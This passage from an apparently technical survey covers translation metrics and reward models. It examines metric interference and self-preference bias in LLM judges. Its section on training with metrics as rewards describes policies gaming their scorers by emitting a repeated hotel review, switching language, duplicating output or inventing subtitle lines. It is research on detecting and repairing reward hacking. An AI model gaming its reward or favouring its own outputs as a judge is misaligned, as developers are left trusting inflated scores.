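| 0 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 0.2 | 0.93 | 1.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 2.33 |
| 1 (the same metric) | 0.93 | 3.73 |

If the errors are independent, metric 2 shows the true gain on average, even though it is a poor metric for single translations. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, metric 2 shows two and a half times the true gain. The correlation between the errors matters, not the correlation between the scores, because two accurate metrics should have similar scores.

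Researchers can easily overlook a relation between two metrics. Garcia Gilabert and colleagues warn that their MBR results may not generalise because COMET-22 both chose the translations and evaluated them. They describe their reranking test as decoupled because COMETKiwi chose the translations and COMET-22 evaluated them. But both metrics were trained on the same human ratings, so that test probably overstates the gains too.

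### Filtering training data

Metrics can also influence a system indirectly, through the choice of its training data. Pombal and colleagues trained copies of a 2-billion-parameter language model, Gemma, on 80,000 translation examples from a pool of 10 million. They picked the examples at random or took those with the highest scores from one of three QE metrics. These are the English–Chinese results:

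| Training data | COMETKiwi | xCOMET, without references | MetricX, without references (lower is better) | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.79 | 69.47 | 3.93 | 24.36 |
| Chosen by COMETKiwi | 72.99 | 73.23 | 2.59 | 26.57 |
| Chosen by xCOMET | 68.54 | 74.75 | 3.30 | 26.13 |
| Chosen by MetricX | 72.08 | 73.81 | 2.44 | 24.04 |

Each metric again gave its best score to the system trained on the data that metric had selected, so these scores can't show which filter is best. But the metrics rarely differed on whether filtering had helped, and COMETKiwi's selection improved every score, including chrF. That makes a real improvement much more likely than in the MBR experiment.

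The effect is probably weaker partly because the metric is never used to choose among the final outputs. Random errors in its scores mostly cancel out over 80,000 examples, but a consistent bias, such as one toward literal translations, does not. Metrics can also change a model's weights more directly when used as the reward.

### Correcting the interfering metric

Pombal and colleagues propose a correction called MINTADJUST, which needs no human ratings:

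1. Take translations from a system that did not use the interfering metric, and score them with that metric and several others.
2. Train a regression model to predict the interfering metric's score from the other scores.
3. Apply the regression model to the system that did use the interfering metric, and replace its score with the prediction.

Suppose translations with certain chrF, MetricX and xCOMET scores normally have a COMET score of about 86. If a system chosen with COMET has those same scores but a COMET score of 89, the correction lowers the 89 to about 86. This also removes any real improvement that only COMET could detect. If the other metrics are related to COMET, their scores are too high as well, so the correction is too small.

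The test used WMT's 2024 data, which included a version of Tower-v2 that used MBR with COMET to choose its outputs. Automatic metrics ranked this system first for all 11 language pairs, but people did not. The table gives soft pairwise accuracy for pairs of systems that include it.

| Scorer | All pairs | Pairs with other strong systems |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.596 | 0.456 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
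| COMET | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| MINTADJUST | 0.828 | 0.685 |

MINTADJUST improved on COMET only slightly. Versions that used other sets of metrics did better, up to 0.866 for all pairs, but with only one affected system, it is hard to know which version to trust. More surprisingly, COMET did as well as MetricX on a system that had been optimized for COMET. Switching to another single metric would not have helped. Of these metrics, chrF is the least related to COMET and was by far the least accurate, so an evaluator needs to be accurate as well as independent.

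### Choosing with several metrics

Another approach is to choose translations with several metrics instead of one. In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) showed that neural metrics overestimate the quality of translations chosen by MBR, whether the same metric or a related one was used to choose them. They then chose translations with an ensemble of metrics, and in their human evaluation these were better than translations chosen with a single metric.

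An ensemble helps to the extent that its members make different errors. If four metrics like the one in the example each have a correlation of 0.5 with quality and their errors are independent, their average score has a correlation of 0.76 with quality. Choosing the best of 20 outputs by that average improves quality by 1.41 standard deviations, compared with 0.93 for a single metric. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, the improvement is only 1.06. Four metrics trained on the same ratings may therefore be little better than one.

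Ensembles are also used for evaluation, where they are harder to game than single metrics but can still be gamed. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* combined two trained reference-based metrics, a QE metric and two LLM judges. The organizers included the judges partly to reduce the advantage of systems that rerank their outputs with trained metrics. But some teams had used the same judging method, GEMBA-ESA, as a reward model. For English–Egyptian Arabic, Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first and Gemini 2.5 Pro eighth, although the GPT-4.1 judge scored Shy-hunyuan-MT at 75.0 and Gemini at 84.5. Possible reasons for such a disagreement include optimization for metrics and the fact that only the judges' prompt named the target language.

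### Removing metric-tuned systems at WMT25

Lavie and colleagues excluded the systems that teams might have tuned on a metric, leaving mainly general-purpose language models and public translation services. This changed system-level agreement for COMET-22 and at least one other scorer.

| Scorer | All systems | Systems unlikely to be tuned | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.770 | +0.060 |
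| MetricX-25, without references | 0.681 | 0.747 | +0.066 |
| COMETKiwi22 | 0.526 | 0.551 | +0.025 |
| Translation-only sentinel | 0.572 | 0.684 | +0.112 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.786 | −0.003 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 0.849 | 0.840 | −0.009 |
| UvA-MT | 0.466 | 0.374 | −0.091 |

Scores improved on the metrics that teams most often use for tuning, but hardly changed on chrF and GPT-4.1. This pattern fits metric interference well. Lavie and colleagues warn developers not to evaluate a system with any metric used in its training.

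Removing systems also changes how hard the rest are to rank, which complicates the evidence. The translation-only sentinel improved the most, although few teams are likely to have tuned a system on a scorer that ignores the source. It may share errors with COMET, since both were trained on WMT ratings with the same type of encoder, or the remaining systems may be easier to rank by fluency. GPT-4.1's stable result doesn't rule out that it overrates its own translations or those of related models, because general-purpose language models stayed in the test.

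### Independent evaluators for reward models

For reward models, the translation results suggest evaluating with a scorer that shares neither training data nor ancestry with the reward model, and having people check some of the outputs. Ancestry includes the pretrained model that a scorer started from and any model that produced its labels. If a reward model starts from a model of family A and learns from preferences labelled by a judge of family B, an evaluator from either family may repeat the reward model's errors. This applies to a judge from family B even though its name and developer differ from the reward model's.

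This rule is hard to follow completely. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, point out that most models are probably related to some degree, because developers train them on similar data or on each other's outputs. How to measure this relation is an open question.

Developers can measure part of the overlap between the reward model's errors and the evaluator's on outputs that two people have rated. They put all the scores on one scale, subtract the first person's ratings from the reward model's scores and the second person's ratings from the evaluator's, and correlate the differences. If they used the same person's ratings for both, that person's mistakes would appear in both differences and make the scorers' errors look related even if they weren't. Two people who make the same mistakes would have a similar effect.

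For some tasks, a program can check the answer without a learned scorer. For example, unit tests can check code, though they only cover what their writers thought to test.

### Self-preference

LLM judges are known to overrate outputs from their own model or a related one, a bias called self-preference. This matters for reward modeling because many of the judges, reward models and policies come from the same few model families.

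Pombal, Rei and Martins tested 12 models as judges on criteria that a program could verify, such as whether an answer contained commas or whether code passed a test. They counted how often each judge marked a criterion as passed when the output had failed it. They then divided the judge's error rate on its own outputs by its error rate on outputs from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

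On the coding tests, GPT-5 had a ratio of about 20, and most of the other judges were also significantly above 1. But 97% of GPT-5's verdicts were right, so its ratio compares rare errors with even rarer ones. On the instruction-following tests, nearly all judges had ratios above 1, but only two results were statistically significant. A majority vote of five judges from different families reduced the bias without removing it. Judges showed much more self-preference when they compared two outputs directly than when they judged them separately.

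On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written criteria, the effect shifted scores by up to 10 points, which can be enough to change a ranking. GPT-5 overrated its own answers by about 4 points relative to a panel of judges, but the two Llama judges scored their own answers more strictly than others'.

Hiding the names of the models does little to reduce judges' bias toward their own answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every medical judge ranked its own answers higher than outside judges did. Revealing which model had written each answer reduced this bias by about 8%. There is also some evidence that judges favor related models. Among judges that assess text and images, *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found a positive bias in nine of 12 pairings of different Qwen-based models.

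But a judge can choose its own wrong answer because it can't tell which answer is right. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) controls for this by replacing the judge's inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model, and counts only the difference between the two results as self-preference. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 judge gave its own inferior answers a 37.6% chance of winning, but only 4.9 points of this remained after the control. Across four earlier studies that the paper repeated, the judges' uncertainty explained an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and only about half of the results stayed statistically significant.

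The part that remained was not limited to weak judges. These are the results for Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes on AlpacaEval:

| Parameters | Chance given to its own inferior answer | Excess over another model's inferior answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 3 billion | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| 7 billion | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

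Larger models chose their own inferior answers less often, but self-preference accounted for a larger share of the cases that remained. A panel of three other language models decided which answers were inferior, so errors by the panel may have affected these figures. Still, the figures give little reason to expect better judges to solve the problem.

The harm from self-preference depends on the comparison. In best-of-n, all the candidates come from one policy, so a bonus that the judge gives to all of them doesn't change their ranking. When a developer compares that policy with one from another family, only one side gets the bonus, which can decide the result. A panel of judges from several families reduces this risk, ideally with no judge from either policy's family.

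Human checks can use fairly few prompts if the gain is large. In the *Hy-MT3* test, the difference between two people's ratings of equally good translations would have a standard deviation of about 22 points. If people rate the chosen output and a random candidate for each of 500 prompts, the average difference has a standard error of about 1 point, which is small enough to confirm a gain of 4 points. Confirming a gain of 1 point as clearly would take nearly 8,000 prompts.

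## Training translation models on the metric

A translation model trained on a metric needs to generate only one translation per sentence, which is an advantage over using the metric to choose among candidates. But training is also riskier, because it can turn an initially rare error that the metric overrates into the model's usual output.

### BLEU, BLEURT and a hotel review

Early work on reinforcement learning for translation mostly used BLEU as the reward. *Aligning Neural Machine Translation Models* (Ramos, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) compared it with COMET and the reference-free COMET-QE. The neural metrics made better rewards, and training on them also raised scores on word-overlap metrics. Because reinforcement learning can be unstable, the researchers first filtered their data, keeping about 500,000 of 4.5 million English–German sentence pairs.

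Other metrics turned out to be unsafe as rewards. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, trained translation models on six metrics, one at a time, in six translation directions. Their method, minimum risk training, samples several candidate translations ŷ of each source x and lowers the expected loss

risk = Σ P(ŷ | x) × Δ(ŷ, y)

where P is the probability that the model gives a candidate, y is the reference, and Δ is a loss that falls as the metric's score rises. In most cases the other metrics stayed fairly stable. But when the researchers trained an English–German model on BLEURT, BLEURT rose by 15% while BLEU fell to almost zero.

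The model trained on BLEURT had learned to output the same garbled German hotel review for many different sentences. The review begins "Lage vom Hotel war grundsätzlich bestens" (roughly "Location of the hotel was basically excellent"), and two nearly identical versions made up more than a third of the model's output on a test set of 3,003 sentences. Although BLEURT compares a translation with a reference, it scored the review 0.87 against the reference "123" and 0.90 against "a". A model trained on another metric, BARTScore, produced long strings of "Mallorca! Mallorca!".

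Yan and colleagues found many similar hotel reviews in the translation training data, which made such sentences easy for the model to generate. They suspect BLEURT's training data had a related bias. BARTScore probably favors repetition for the same reason UvA-MT does, since both score a text by its probability under a language model.

Mixing the metric's loss with the ordinary training loss, which rewards the model for predicting each word of the reference, prevented the collapse. So did training on BLEURT together with BERTScore or COMET, after which the model stopped repeating itself. Yan and colleagues point out that their method finds a flaw in a metric only if some other metric doesn't share it.

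### Quality estimation as the reward

A QE model needs only source sentences, so it can guide training in languages with few human translations. He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*, tested this with a simple algorithm called RAFT:

1. The policy translates each of 1,024 source sentences eight times.
2. The QE model scores the eight translations, and the program keeps the best one.
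3. The policy trains on the 1,024 winners, and the cycle repeats with new sentences.

The experiment covered 12 settings, combining three QE models, two policies (the language model LLaMA-2-7B and the translation model NLLB-200-1.3B) and two groups of languages. The high-resource group paired English with German and Chinese. The low-resource group paired Ukrainian with English and Czech. Both policies had already trained on human translations.

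In many of these settings the reward kept rising while the translations got worse. One Chinese heading shows why. These are the scores that COMET-QE-DA, a QE model trained on direct assessment ratings, gave to three English translations:

| Translation | Fault | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "The rule of drinking Red Label Whisky:" | none | 2.84 |
| The same heading, followed by five invented rules | too long | 5.60 |
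| "So trinkt man Red-Label-Whisky:" | German instead of English | 4.58 |

Choosing the best of eight and then training on the winners can spread such errors very quickly. Suppose a share p of the policy's translations contains an error that always gets the highest score. The share of winners with the error is then

1 − (1 − p)⁸

If the policy copied its training examples perfectly, an error in 0.1% of translations would reach 0.8% after one round, 6% after two, 40% after three and 98% after four. Real training is slower because each round changes the policy only a little. But He and colleagues saw the same pattern, in which length and language errors stayed rare for much of the training and then surged.

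The worst results came from NLLB on the low-resource languages. These are averages over four translation directions, with COMET-QE-DA as the reward:

| Training | COMET | BLEURT | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human translations only | 71.2 | 59.4 | 39.5 |
| Then RAFT | 73.6 | 41.4 | 20.7 |
| Then RAFT with a penalty for length and language errors | 79.3 | 65.9 | 49.8 |

After plain RAFT, much of the output was in the wrong language, yet COMET rose by 2.4 points, so a developer who checked only COMET would have seen an improvement. COMET and COMET-QE are related metrics, and neither seems to penalize this error. For Czech–Ukrainian, COMET rose from 57.3 to 73.8 while BLEURT fell from 43.4 to 30.1.

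For the penalty in the last row, a program rejects a translation if a language detector finds the wrong language, or if the ratio of its length to the source's length is outside the range that covers the most common half of the ratios in the training data. The length rule probably rejects some good translations too, but this does little harm when there are seven other candidates.

Plain RAFT sometimes worked as well as RAFT with the penalty. On the low-resource languages, LLaMA gained 11.0 BLEURT points without the penalty and 10.9 with it. In another test on those languages, LLaMA improved more from RAFT with the penalty on about 10,000 untranslated sentences than from up to 3 million extra sentence pairs collected from the web. That may be because the web pairs were of poor quality.

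Professional translators compared LLaMA's translations before and after training with the penalty. They judged the new version better or equally good in 92.5% of cases for English–Chinese and 87.3% for Chinese–English. The comparison did not cover the low-resource settings in which plain RAFT had collapsed.

### What the rules missed

The rules cannot detect hallucinations (invented content) that have a normal length and are in the right language. A translation of "The meeting is on Tuesday" that gives the wrong day would also pass. Language detectors are unreliable for languages with very little text, which are among the languages that would benefit most from training without human translations.

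In one setting, the penalty did not help. With the QE model UniTE-MUP as the reward, NLLB's BLEURT score on the high-resource languages fell from 61.2 to 61.0 without the penalty and to 60.5 with it. He et al. suspect that other kinds of error were responsible.

Gains were also uneven across translation directions. Training NLLB with the penalty and COMET-QE-MQM, a version of COMET-QE tuned on MQM scores, raised German–English BLEURT from 52.5 to 71.8 but lowered English–German from 74.8 to 74.4. The policy improved most in the direction where the reward was easiest to raise. An average over all directions would hide the small loss.

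### Checking the language and the words

Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, found similar faults in newer QE models. They trained on MetricX-24 with GRPO, an algorithm that compares each translation with others of the same source. For a group of candidates with rewards r_1, r_2 and so on, the advantage of candidate i is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

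Training makes candidates with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

One small policy learned to output every translation twice. MetricX-24 can score with or without a reference, and it apparently treated the second copy as a perfectly matching reference. Larger policies didn't learn to do this, but LLaMAX, a multilingual version of Llama 3, learned to write in the wrong language.

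The researchers' method, WALAR, gives the lowest possible reward, −25, to a translation in the wrong language. Otherwise the reward is

r = MetricX score + 20 × F1

The MetricX score runs from −25 to 0. F1 measures how well the words of the source and the translation match. A program pairs them using word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning). Precision is the share of the translation's words that are paired, and recall is the share of the source's words that are. If a ten-word source has a twenty-word translation in which ten words match and ten are invented, precision is 0.5, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.67. The invented words lower the reward by about 6.7 points.

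The table shows what each part of the reward contributed. The last two columns cover translation from seven languages into many others. spBLEU is a version of BLEU for multilingual text. In the xCOMET figures, output in the wrong language scores zero.

| Reward for LLaMAX | Wrong language | Average length in tokens | spBLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 7.7% | 83.0 | 15.7 | 65.7 |
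| MetricX only | 92.4% | 40.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| MetricX and language check | 4.0% | 79.1 | 12.4 | 70.8 |
| MetricX, language check and word matching | 4.4% | 65.2 | 18.1 | 70.3 |

Word matching brought the average length close to the 62.0 tokens of human references. xCOMET scores were higher for the longer translations produced without word matching, but spBLEU scores were clearly higher for the full method. Liu and colleagues relied on spBLEU when they set the weight to 20, because training on one neural metric may inflate the scores of others. At a weight of 25, results were worse on all three of their metrics.

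With the word-matching reward, copying a source word into the translation raises F1, because the word matches itself perfectly. The researchers had to add a second program to find stretches of foreign-language text and exclude them from the match. The method may also miss a wrong day, because "Tuesday" and "giovedì" (Thursday) are close enough in meaning that they could be matched. It could also penalize free translations, because their words match the source less closely.

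People compared the final model with the original LLaMAX on two language pairs. They preferred the final model's translations in 42% of cases for Azerbaijani–Portuguese, with 34% ties, and in 51% for English–Kannada, with 39% ties. These results confirm that the model improved, but not that word matching caused the improvement.

### Hybrid rewards

Another fix is to combine the neural metric with a score that makes different mistakes. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Translation with Thought* that a policy trained only on COMET or COMETKiwi drifted toward paraphrasing vaguely and copying source words. Its neural scores rose while its BLEU score fell quickly. They therefore used the sum of BLEU and COMET as the reward, and both scores rose during training. However, this method needs a reference for every training sentence, so it loses the main advantage of QE.

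In *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*, Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026) used a reward that needs no references, the average of COMETKiwi and LaBSE, a model that measures how similar two sentences in different languages are in meaning. The two scores correlated at only 0.53 on the policy's translations, so each added information. They trained two sizes of NLLB to translate English into 13 languages, and scores on chrF++, a variant of chrF that was not part of the reward, improved for all 13.

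Most of the gains were small. For Traditional Chinese, where the smaller model gained 3.9 points, annotators preferred the new translations in 68% of cases and the old ones in 8%. They had no clear preference between new and old translations for Turkish, Bengali or Polish. For Yoruba, the larger model gained only 0.1 points on chrF++ and got slightly worse on COMET-22, which the researchers suspect was due to gaming the reward. COMETKiwi was also worse than LaBSE at distinguishing good Yoruba translations from bad ones.

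Tibetan improved at first, but in a longer run chrF++ fell below 2. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues blame the way GRPO calculates advantages. They add 0.0001 to the standard deviation in the formula above to avoid dividing by zero. Suppose a group has two candidates:

| Rewards | Difference | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.8 | 0.2 | −1.00 and 1.00 |
| 0.700 and 0.701 | 0.001 | −0.83 and 0.83 |

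The second difference is 200 times smaller and may be pure noise, but it changes the policy almost as much as the first. This becomes dangerous late in training, when all candidates get similar scores. A better metric might not prevent the problem, so the researchers recommend testing the policy on separate data during training and keeping the best version.

Some rewards discourage specific bad behaviors. *PEGRL* (2026) trains a policy to correct its own translations. It gives the policy no reward for leaving a translation unchanged if the estimated quality is below 0.95, and it lowers the reward for overlong output.

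Rewards can also apply to parts of a translation. Liu and colleagues describe a 2025 method from Ramos's group that uses xCOMET's error marks to reward individual tokens, with larger penalties for more severe errors. The policy can then learn that "Tuesday" was wrong and the rest of the sentence was fine. This feedback is more precise, but the metric is no more accurate, so the tokens in any error xCOMET misses are treated as correct. The method also relies heavily on reference translations.

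### Updating the reward model

Developers can retrain the scorer as the policy changes instead of adding checks to a fixed one. In *RIVAL*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on Chinese video subtitles to prefer GPT-4o's English translations to those of the policy, a smaller language model called Qwen2.5-7B. The reward model chose GPT-4o's translation 99.5% of the time, but the policy still learned to exploit it by translating lines that did not exist in the source.

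The reward model's high accuracy was little protection because it had been trained only on translations from GPT-4o and the untrained policy. It could achieve that accuracy by telling the two models' styles apart, without judging quality. The policy's style then changed during training, and the reward model had no training examples of its new output.

RIVAL repeats two steps:

1. The reward model trains to widen the gap between its scores for the strong translations and for the policy's current ones. Some of the policy's older translations stay in the data.
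2. The policy trains to raise its own score.

These are the results for subtitles, with GPT-4o as the judge of accuracy:

| Version | Accuracy (GPT-4o) | COMETKiwi |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 2.52 | 64.0 |
| Trained to copy GPT-4o's translations | 2.97 | 65.9 |
| RIVAL, round 1 | 2.69 | 65.2 |
| RIVAL, round 2 | 3.28 | 66.3 |
| RIVAL, round 3 | 3.06 | 66.5 |

Updating the reward model once helped considerably, but a second update lowered accuracy while COMETKiwi scores kept rising. GPT-4o supplied the strong translations and also evaluated the results, so some of the gain may reflect similarity to GPT-4o.

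For news translation, Li and colleagues gave the reward model an additional output that predicts BLEU. This output learns from references, but the policy can then train without them. English–Chinese BLEU rose from 34.8 to 39.4 over the three rounds. Without the additional output, BLEU fell from 33.3 to 30.1, although COMETKiwi rose in both cases. BLEU for English–German, which was not part of the training, fell from 27.2 to 25.3 with the full method and to 22.2 when the policy simply copied good translations.

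RIVAL also assumes that the strong translation is always the better one. This becomes less true as the policy improves. If the policy's translation is better in 30% of pairs, 30% of the reward model's labels are wrong.

### What each repair assumes

| Repair | Assumption | Known failure or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Length and language rules (He and colleagues) | a simple program can detect the important errors | invented content of normal length |
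| Word matching (Liu and colleagues) | most source words have a partner in a good translation | rewards copied source words |
| Adding BLEU (Ye and colleagues) | references are good and good translations resemble them | needs references |
| Adding LaBSE (Garcia-Estrada and colleagues) | the two scorers make different errors | did little for Arabic, suspected gaming in Yoruba |
| Updating the reward model (Li and colleagues) | a stronger translator is available and stays stronger | accuracy fell in the third round |

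The rules work best against known errors, because someone has to notice that a policy switches languages before writing a rule against it. Updating the reward model can address an error that nobody has described, as long as the policy already makes it and the strong translator doesn't. Combining scorers needs neither condition, but it doesn't protect against an error if all the scorers overrate translations that contain it. The methods are compatible, and WALAR and RIVAL each combine two of them.

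The reported gains are hard to compare because the studies used different policies, languages and metrics. None tested all five repairs on the same policy.

### The same curve in general language models

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, gives the standard description of overoptimization in language models. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained the policy on a different reward model and used the gold model to check whether the policy's answers were really improving. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold score rose and then fell.

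The distance moved, d, is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how much the policy's output probabilities have changed. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives the fitted curve as

R(d) = d × (α − β log d)

R is the gain in the gold score. α and β depend on the size of the reward model and on how much data it trained on. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at

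d = e^(α/β − 1)

With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the curve looks like this:

| Distance d | 1.0 | 2.7 | 5.0 | 7.4 | 10.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True gain R | 1.00 | 1.36 | 0.98 | 0.00 | −1.51 |

The gain falls to zero at e (about 2.7) times the distance at which it peaks, whatever the values of α and β. Beyond that distance, the policy is worse than it was before training.

This also happens with direct alignment methods, which train the policy on human preferences without a separate reward model. The 2024 paper measured quality by win rates judged by GPT-4 and found that the same formula described these methods' results well. A quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall in quality is better established than the exact formula.

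*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the original work found no clear law for the amount of preference data. A developer therefore can't use that work to calculate how many more comparisons would delay the peak by a given amount.

Translation shows a similar rise and fall, though less regularly. When He and colleagues used COMET-QE-DA as the reward, BLEURT scores rose and then fell in two of four settings, fell from the start in another, and did not fall in the last. They plotted quality against training rounds instead of KL divergence, so the curves aren't directly comparable. The drop can also be much more sudden in translation, where a policy may switch to another language within a few rounds. As the selection arithmetic above shows, this can happen when an overrated error is easy to produce. A smooth curve is more likely when a reward model slightly overrates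 many features, such as length and confident wording.

### Whether the same repairs work

A KL divergence penalty is the usual constraint on policies trained with reward models, and Ouyang and colleagues used one in 2022. If true quality depended only on d, a penalty could stop the policy near peak quality but could not raise that peak. The translation results give little reason to rely on a penalty. LLaMAX's wrong-language output reached 92% despite a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues tried four penalty weights from 0 to 0.05 on two languages and found almost no difference. Their training changed only a small set of added parameters, which may have kept the policy close to its starting point even without a penalty.

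Correcting for length worked less well in general language models than in translation. The 2024 paper on direct alignment added a length correction to the training objective, but the correction did not reduce overoptimization and may have made it worse. Good answers to a question vary in length far more than good translations of a sentence, so a length correction can easily penalize useful detail or leave the policy to exploit something other than length.

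Combining reward models, like combining metrics, should help only if their errors differ. BERTScore could correct BLEURT's high scores for hotel reviews because it did not also score those reviews highly, but reward models trained on the same comparisons might all overrate the same confident answer.

RLHF involved refreshing the reward model from the beginning. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues collected new human comparisons throughout training. When they used only comparisons from the start of training, the policy for the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so rallies went on endlessly. RIVAL's subtitle policy failed for much the same reason, since its first reward model had never seen the kind of output it was now scoring. Christiano and colleagues had people compare clips of the policy's behavior and choose either one, while RIVAL always labels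 the strong translator's version as better. For a policy close to the level of its strong translator, people would have to judge at least some of the new pairs.

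## Testing reward models and LLM judges by the same methods

Developers usually choose a reward model by its benchmark score. Like WMT's metrics task, these benchmarks measure how often a scorer agrees with people or with known correct answers. Their designers therefore face problems that translation researchers already know, such as ties and misleading correlations.

### How rarely the fields cite each other

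To measure how separate the two fields are, Gehrmann collected up to 300 papers on evaluation metrics and up to 300 on reward models for each year from 2021 to 2025. Each field's papers contained about 10,000 citations a year. A cited paper counted towards a field if its title or abstract contained a typical word, such as "metric" or "reward". Fewer than 10% of citations were to papers in the other field. Almost 40% of the citations in reward-model papers were to other work on rewards, while 15–20% of those in metrics papers were to other metrics papers.

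The word lists are crude, and Gehrmann warns against relying on the exact figures, but the pattern was stable over the years and in smaller samples. Reward-model papers also tend to cite newer work. In 2025, the papers they cited were 3.6 years old on average, compared with 5.0 years for metrics papers, and Mathur and colleagues' paper on outlier systems was already five years old.

### Two experiments across the divide

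Gehrmann also tested scorers from each field on the other field's task. M-RewardBench, a multilingual benchmark for reward models, includes pairs of translations, and the scorer has to pick the one that people rated higher. The M-RewardBench paper found that language models struggled when the two ratings were close, and called for more sophisticated methods. It did not test a translation metric, so Gehrmann ran the 2022 version of COMETKiwi, which has only 550 million parameters, on the hard pairs. The table shows the percentage of correct choices.

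| Scorer | German–English | English–German | Chinese–English | English–Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71 | 61 | 77 | 80 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 62 | 69 | 76 | 79 |
| COMETKiwi | 59 | 68 | 59 | 86 |

Gehrmann concludes that the methods the benchmark's creators asked for already exist. The results support this only for translation out of English, since COMETKiwi came last in both directions into English. Even its 6-point lead over GPT-4o in English–Chinese could be chance. All the percentages are whole numbers, which suggests about 100 pairs per direction, and with that many pairs the difference between two scorers has a standard error of around 5 or 6 points. COMETKiwi's 18-point deficit in Chinese–English is probably too large to be chance.

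The second experiment used SEAHORSE, a set of over 100,000 human judgments of summaries in several languages. Gehrmann gave language models the annotators' instructions and asked whether each of 7,793 summaries was supported by its source article. A dedicated model trained on SEAHORSE data correlated at 0.59 with the human judgments, while none of the prompted language models exceeded 0.50. The two reasoning models tested, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave the same answer on 89% of the summaries, while human annotators agreed on only 73%. The two models probably rely on the same features, which may not be the ones that mattered to the annotators.

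The dedicated model had an advantage because it learned from the same data set, including any habits particular to the annotators. Its lead might shrink on summaries rated by other people.

### Current reward-model benchmarks

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instructions, math, safety, focus (staying on topic) and ties. In every domain except ties, the reward model scores one good answer and three bad ones and gets credit if the good one scores highest, so random choice would be right 25% of the time. About 70% of the prompts are unpublished questions from real users, so reward models are less likely to have trained on them. Leading models scored at least 20 points lower than on the first RewardBench, and the best averaged 84.1%.

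*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which has two parts. The first contains 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. The second contains 2,555 prompts, each with 32 answers from one model that a program can check for correctness. This part measures how often the reward model's top-rated answer is correct as the number of candidates grows from 1 to 32. On coding problems, many reward models eventually made worse choices as candidates were added, as would happen if they greatly overrated a few wrong answers.

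Newer benchmarks cover narrower uses. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow the preferences of individual users, and *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) tests them on long research reports.

### Whether best-answer accuracy is a system-level test

Gehrmann argues that RewardBench 2's accuracy is closer to a system-level assessment than to a segment-level one, and that the lack of segment-level tests may help explain why benchmark scores predict training results poorly. But RewardBench 2 is a segment-level test by the definitions used in translation, because it compares answers to a single prompt and never averages a system's scores.

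Frick and colleagues ran both kinds of test on the Chatbot Arena votes. For the segment-level test, they measured how often a reward model chose the answer the voter preferred. For the system-level test, they used the reward model to rank the 20 language models that had written the answers, and compared this ranking with the one from human votes. When they later trained policies, segment-level accuracy predicted the results best, while agreement on the ranking of models had almost no relation to them. One would expect this, because the training used differences between answers to the same prompt.

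Gehrmann is right that accuracy doesn't measure calibration, meaning whether the size of a score can be trusted. Neither benchmark tests whether a given reward means the same quality for different prompts, which matters when a developer filters data with a fixed threshold. One of PPE's measures uses rewards to classify answers as correct or incorrect, but it first rescales the scores within each prompt, which removes the arbitrary constants added to each prompt's scores that would cause errors in such a filter.

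A segment-level test can also partly measure whether a scorer recognises which model wrote an answer. In RewardBench 2's safety domain, some answers come from models chosen for being unsafe, so a scorer might do well by recognising their style, as RIVAL's first reward model probably did. Malik and colleagues avoided this problem for precise instructions by taking all four answers from the same model. They also found that reward models rank their own base model's answers slightly higher than other reward models do, so the choice of models that write the answers can affect which reward model looks best.

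### Ties and near-equal answers

PPE leaves out votes in which people called the two answers equal, so it doesn't penalize a reward model for strongly preferring one of two equally good answers. Translation researchers could not ignore ties so easily, because over half the pairs in some of their data were tied.

When Malik and colleagues asked LLM judges to rate each answer from 1 to 10, several answers often got the same rating. A judge gets half a point if the correct answer ties for first place with one other, a third of a point for a three-way tie and a quarter for a four-way tie. Breaking ties at random would earn the same score on average, so coarse ratings are penalized less than they were under WMT's older formulas. The judges have another small advantage because each was tested with two kinds of prompt and only the better result counted.

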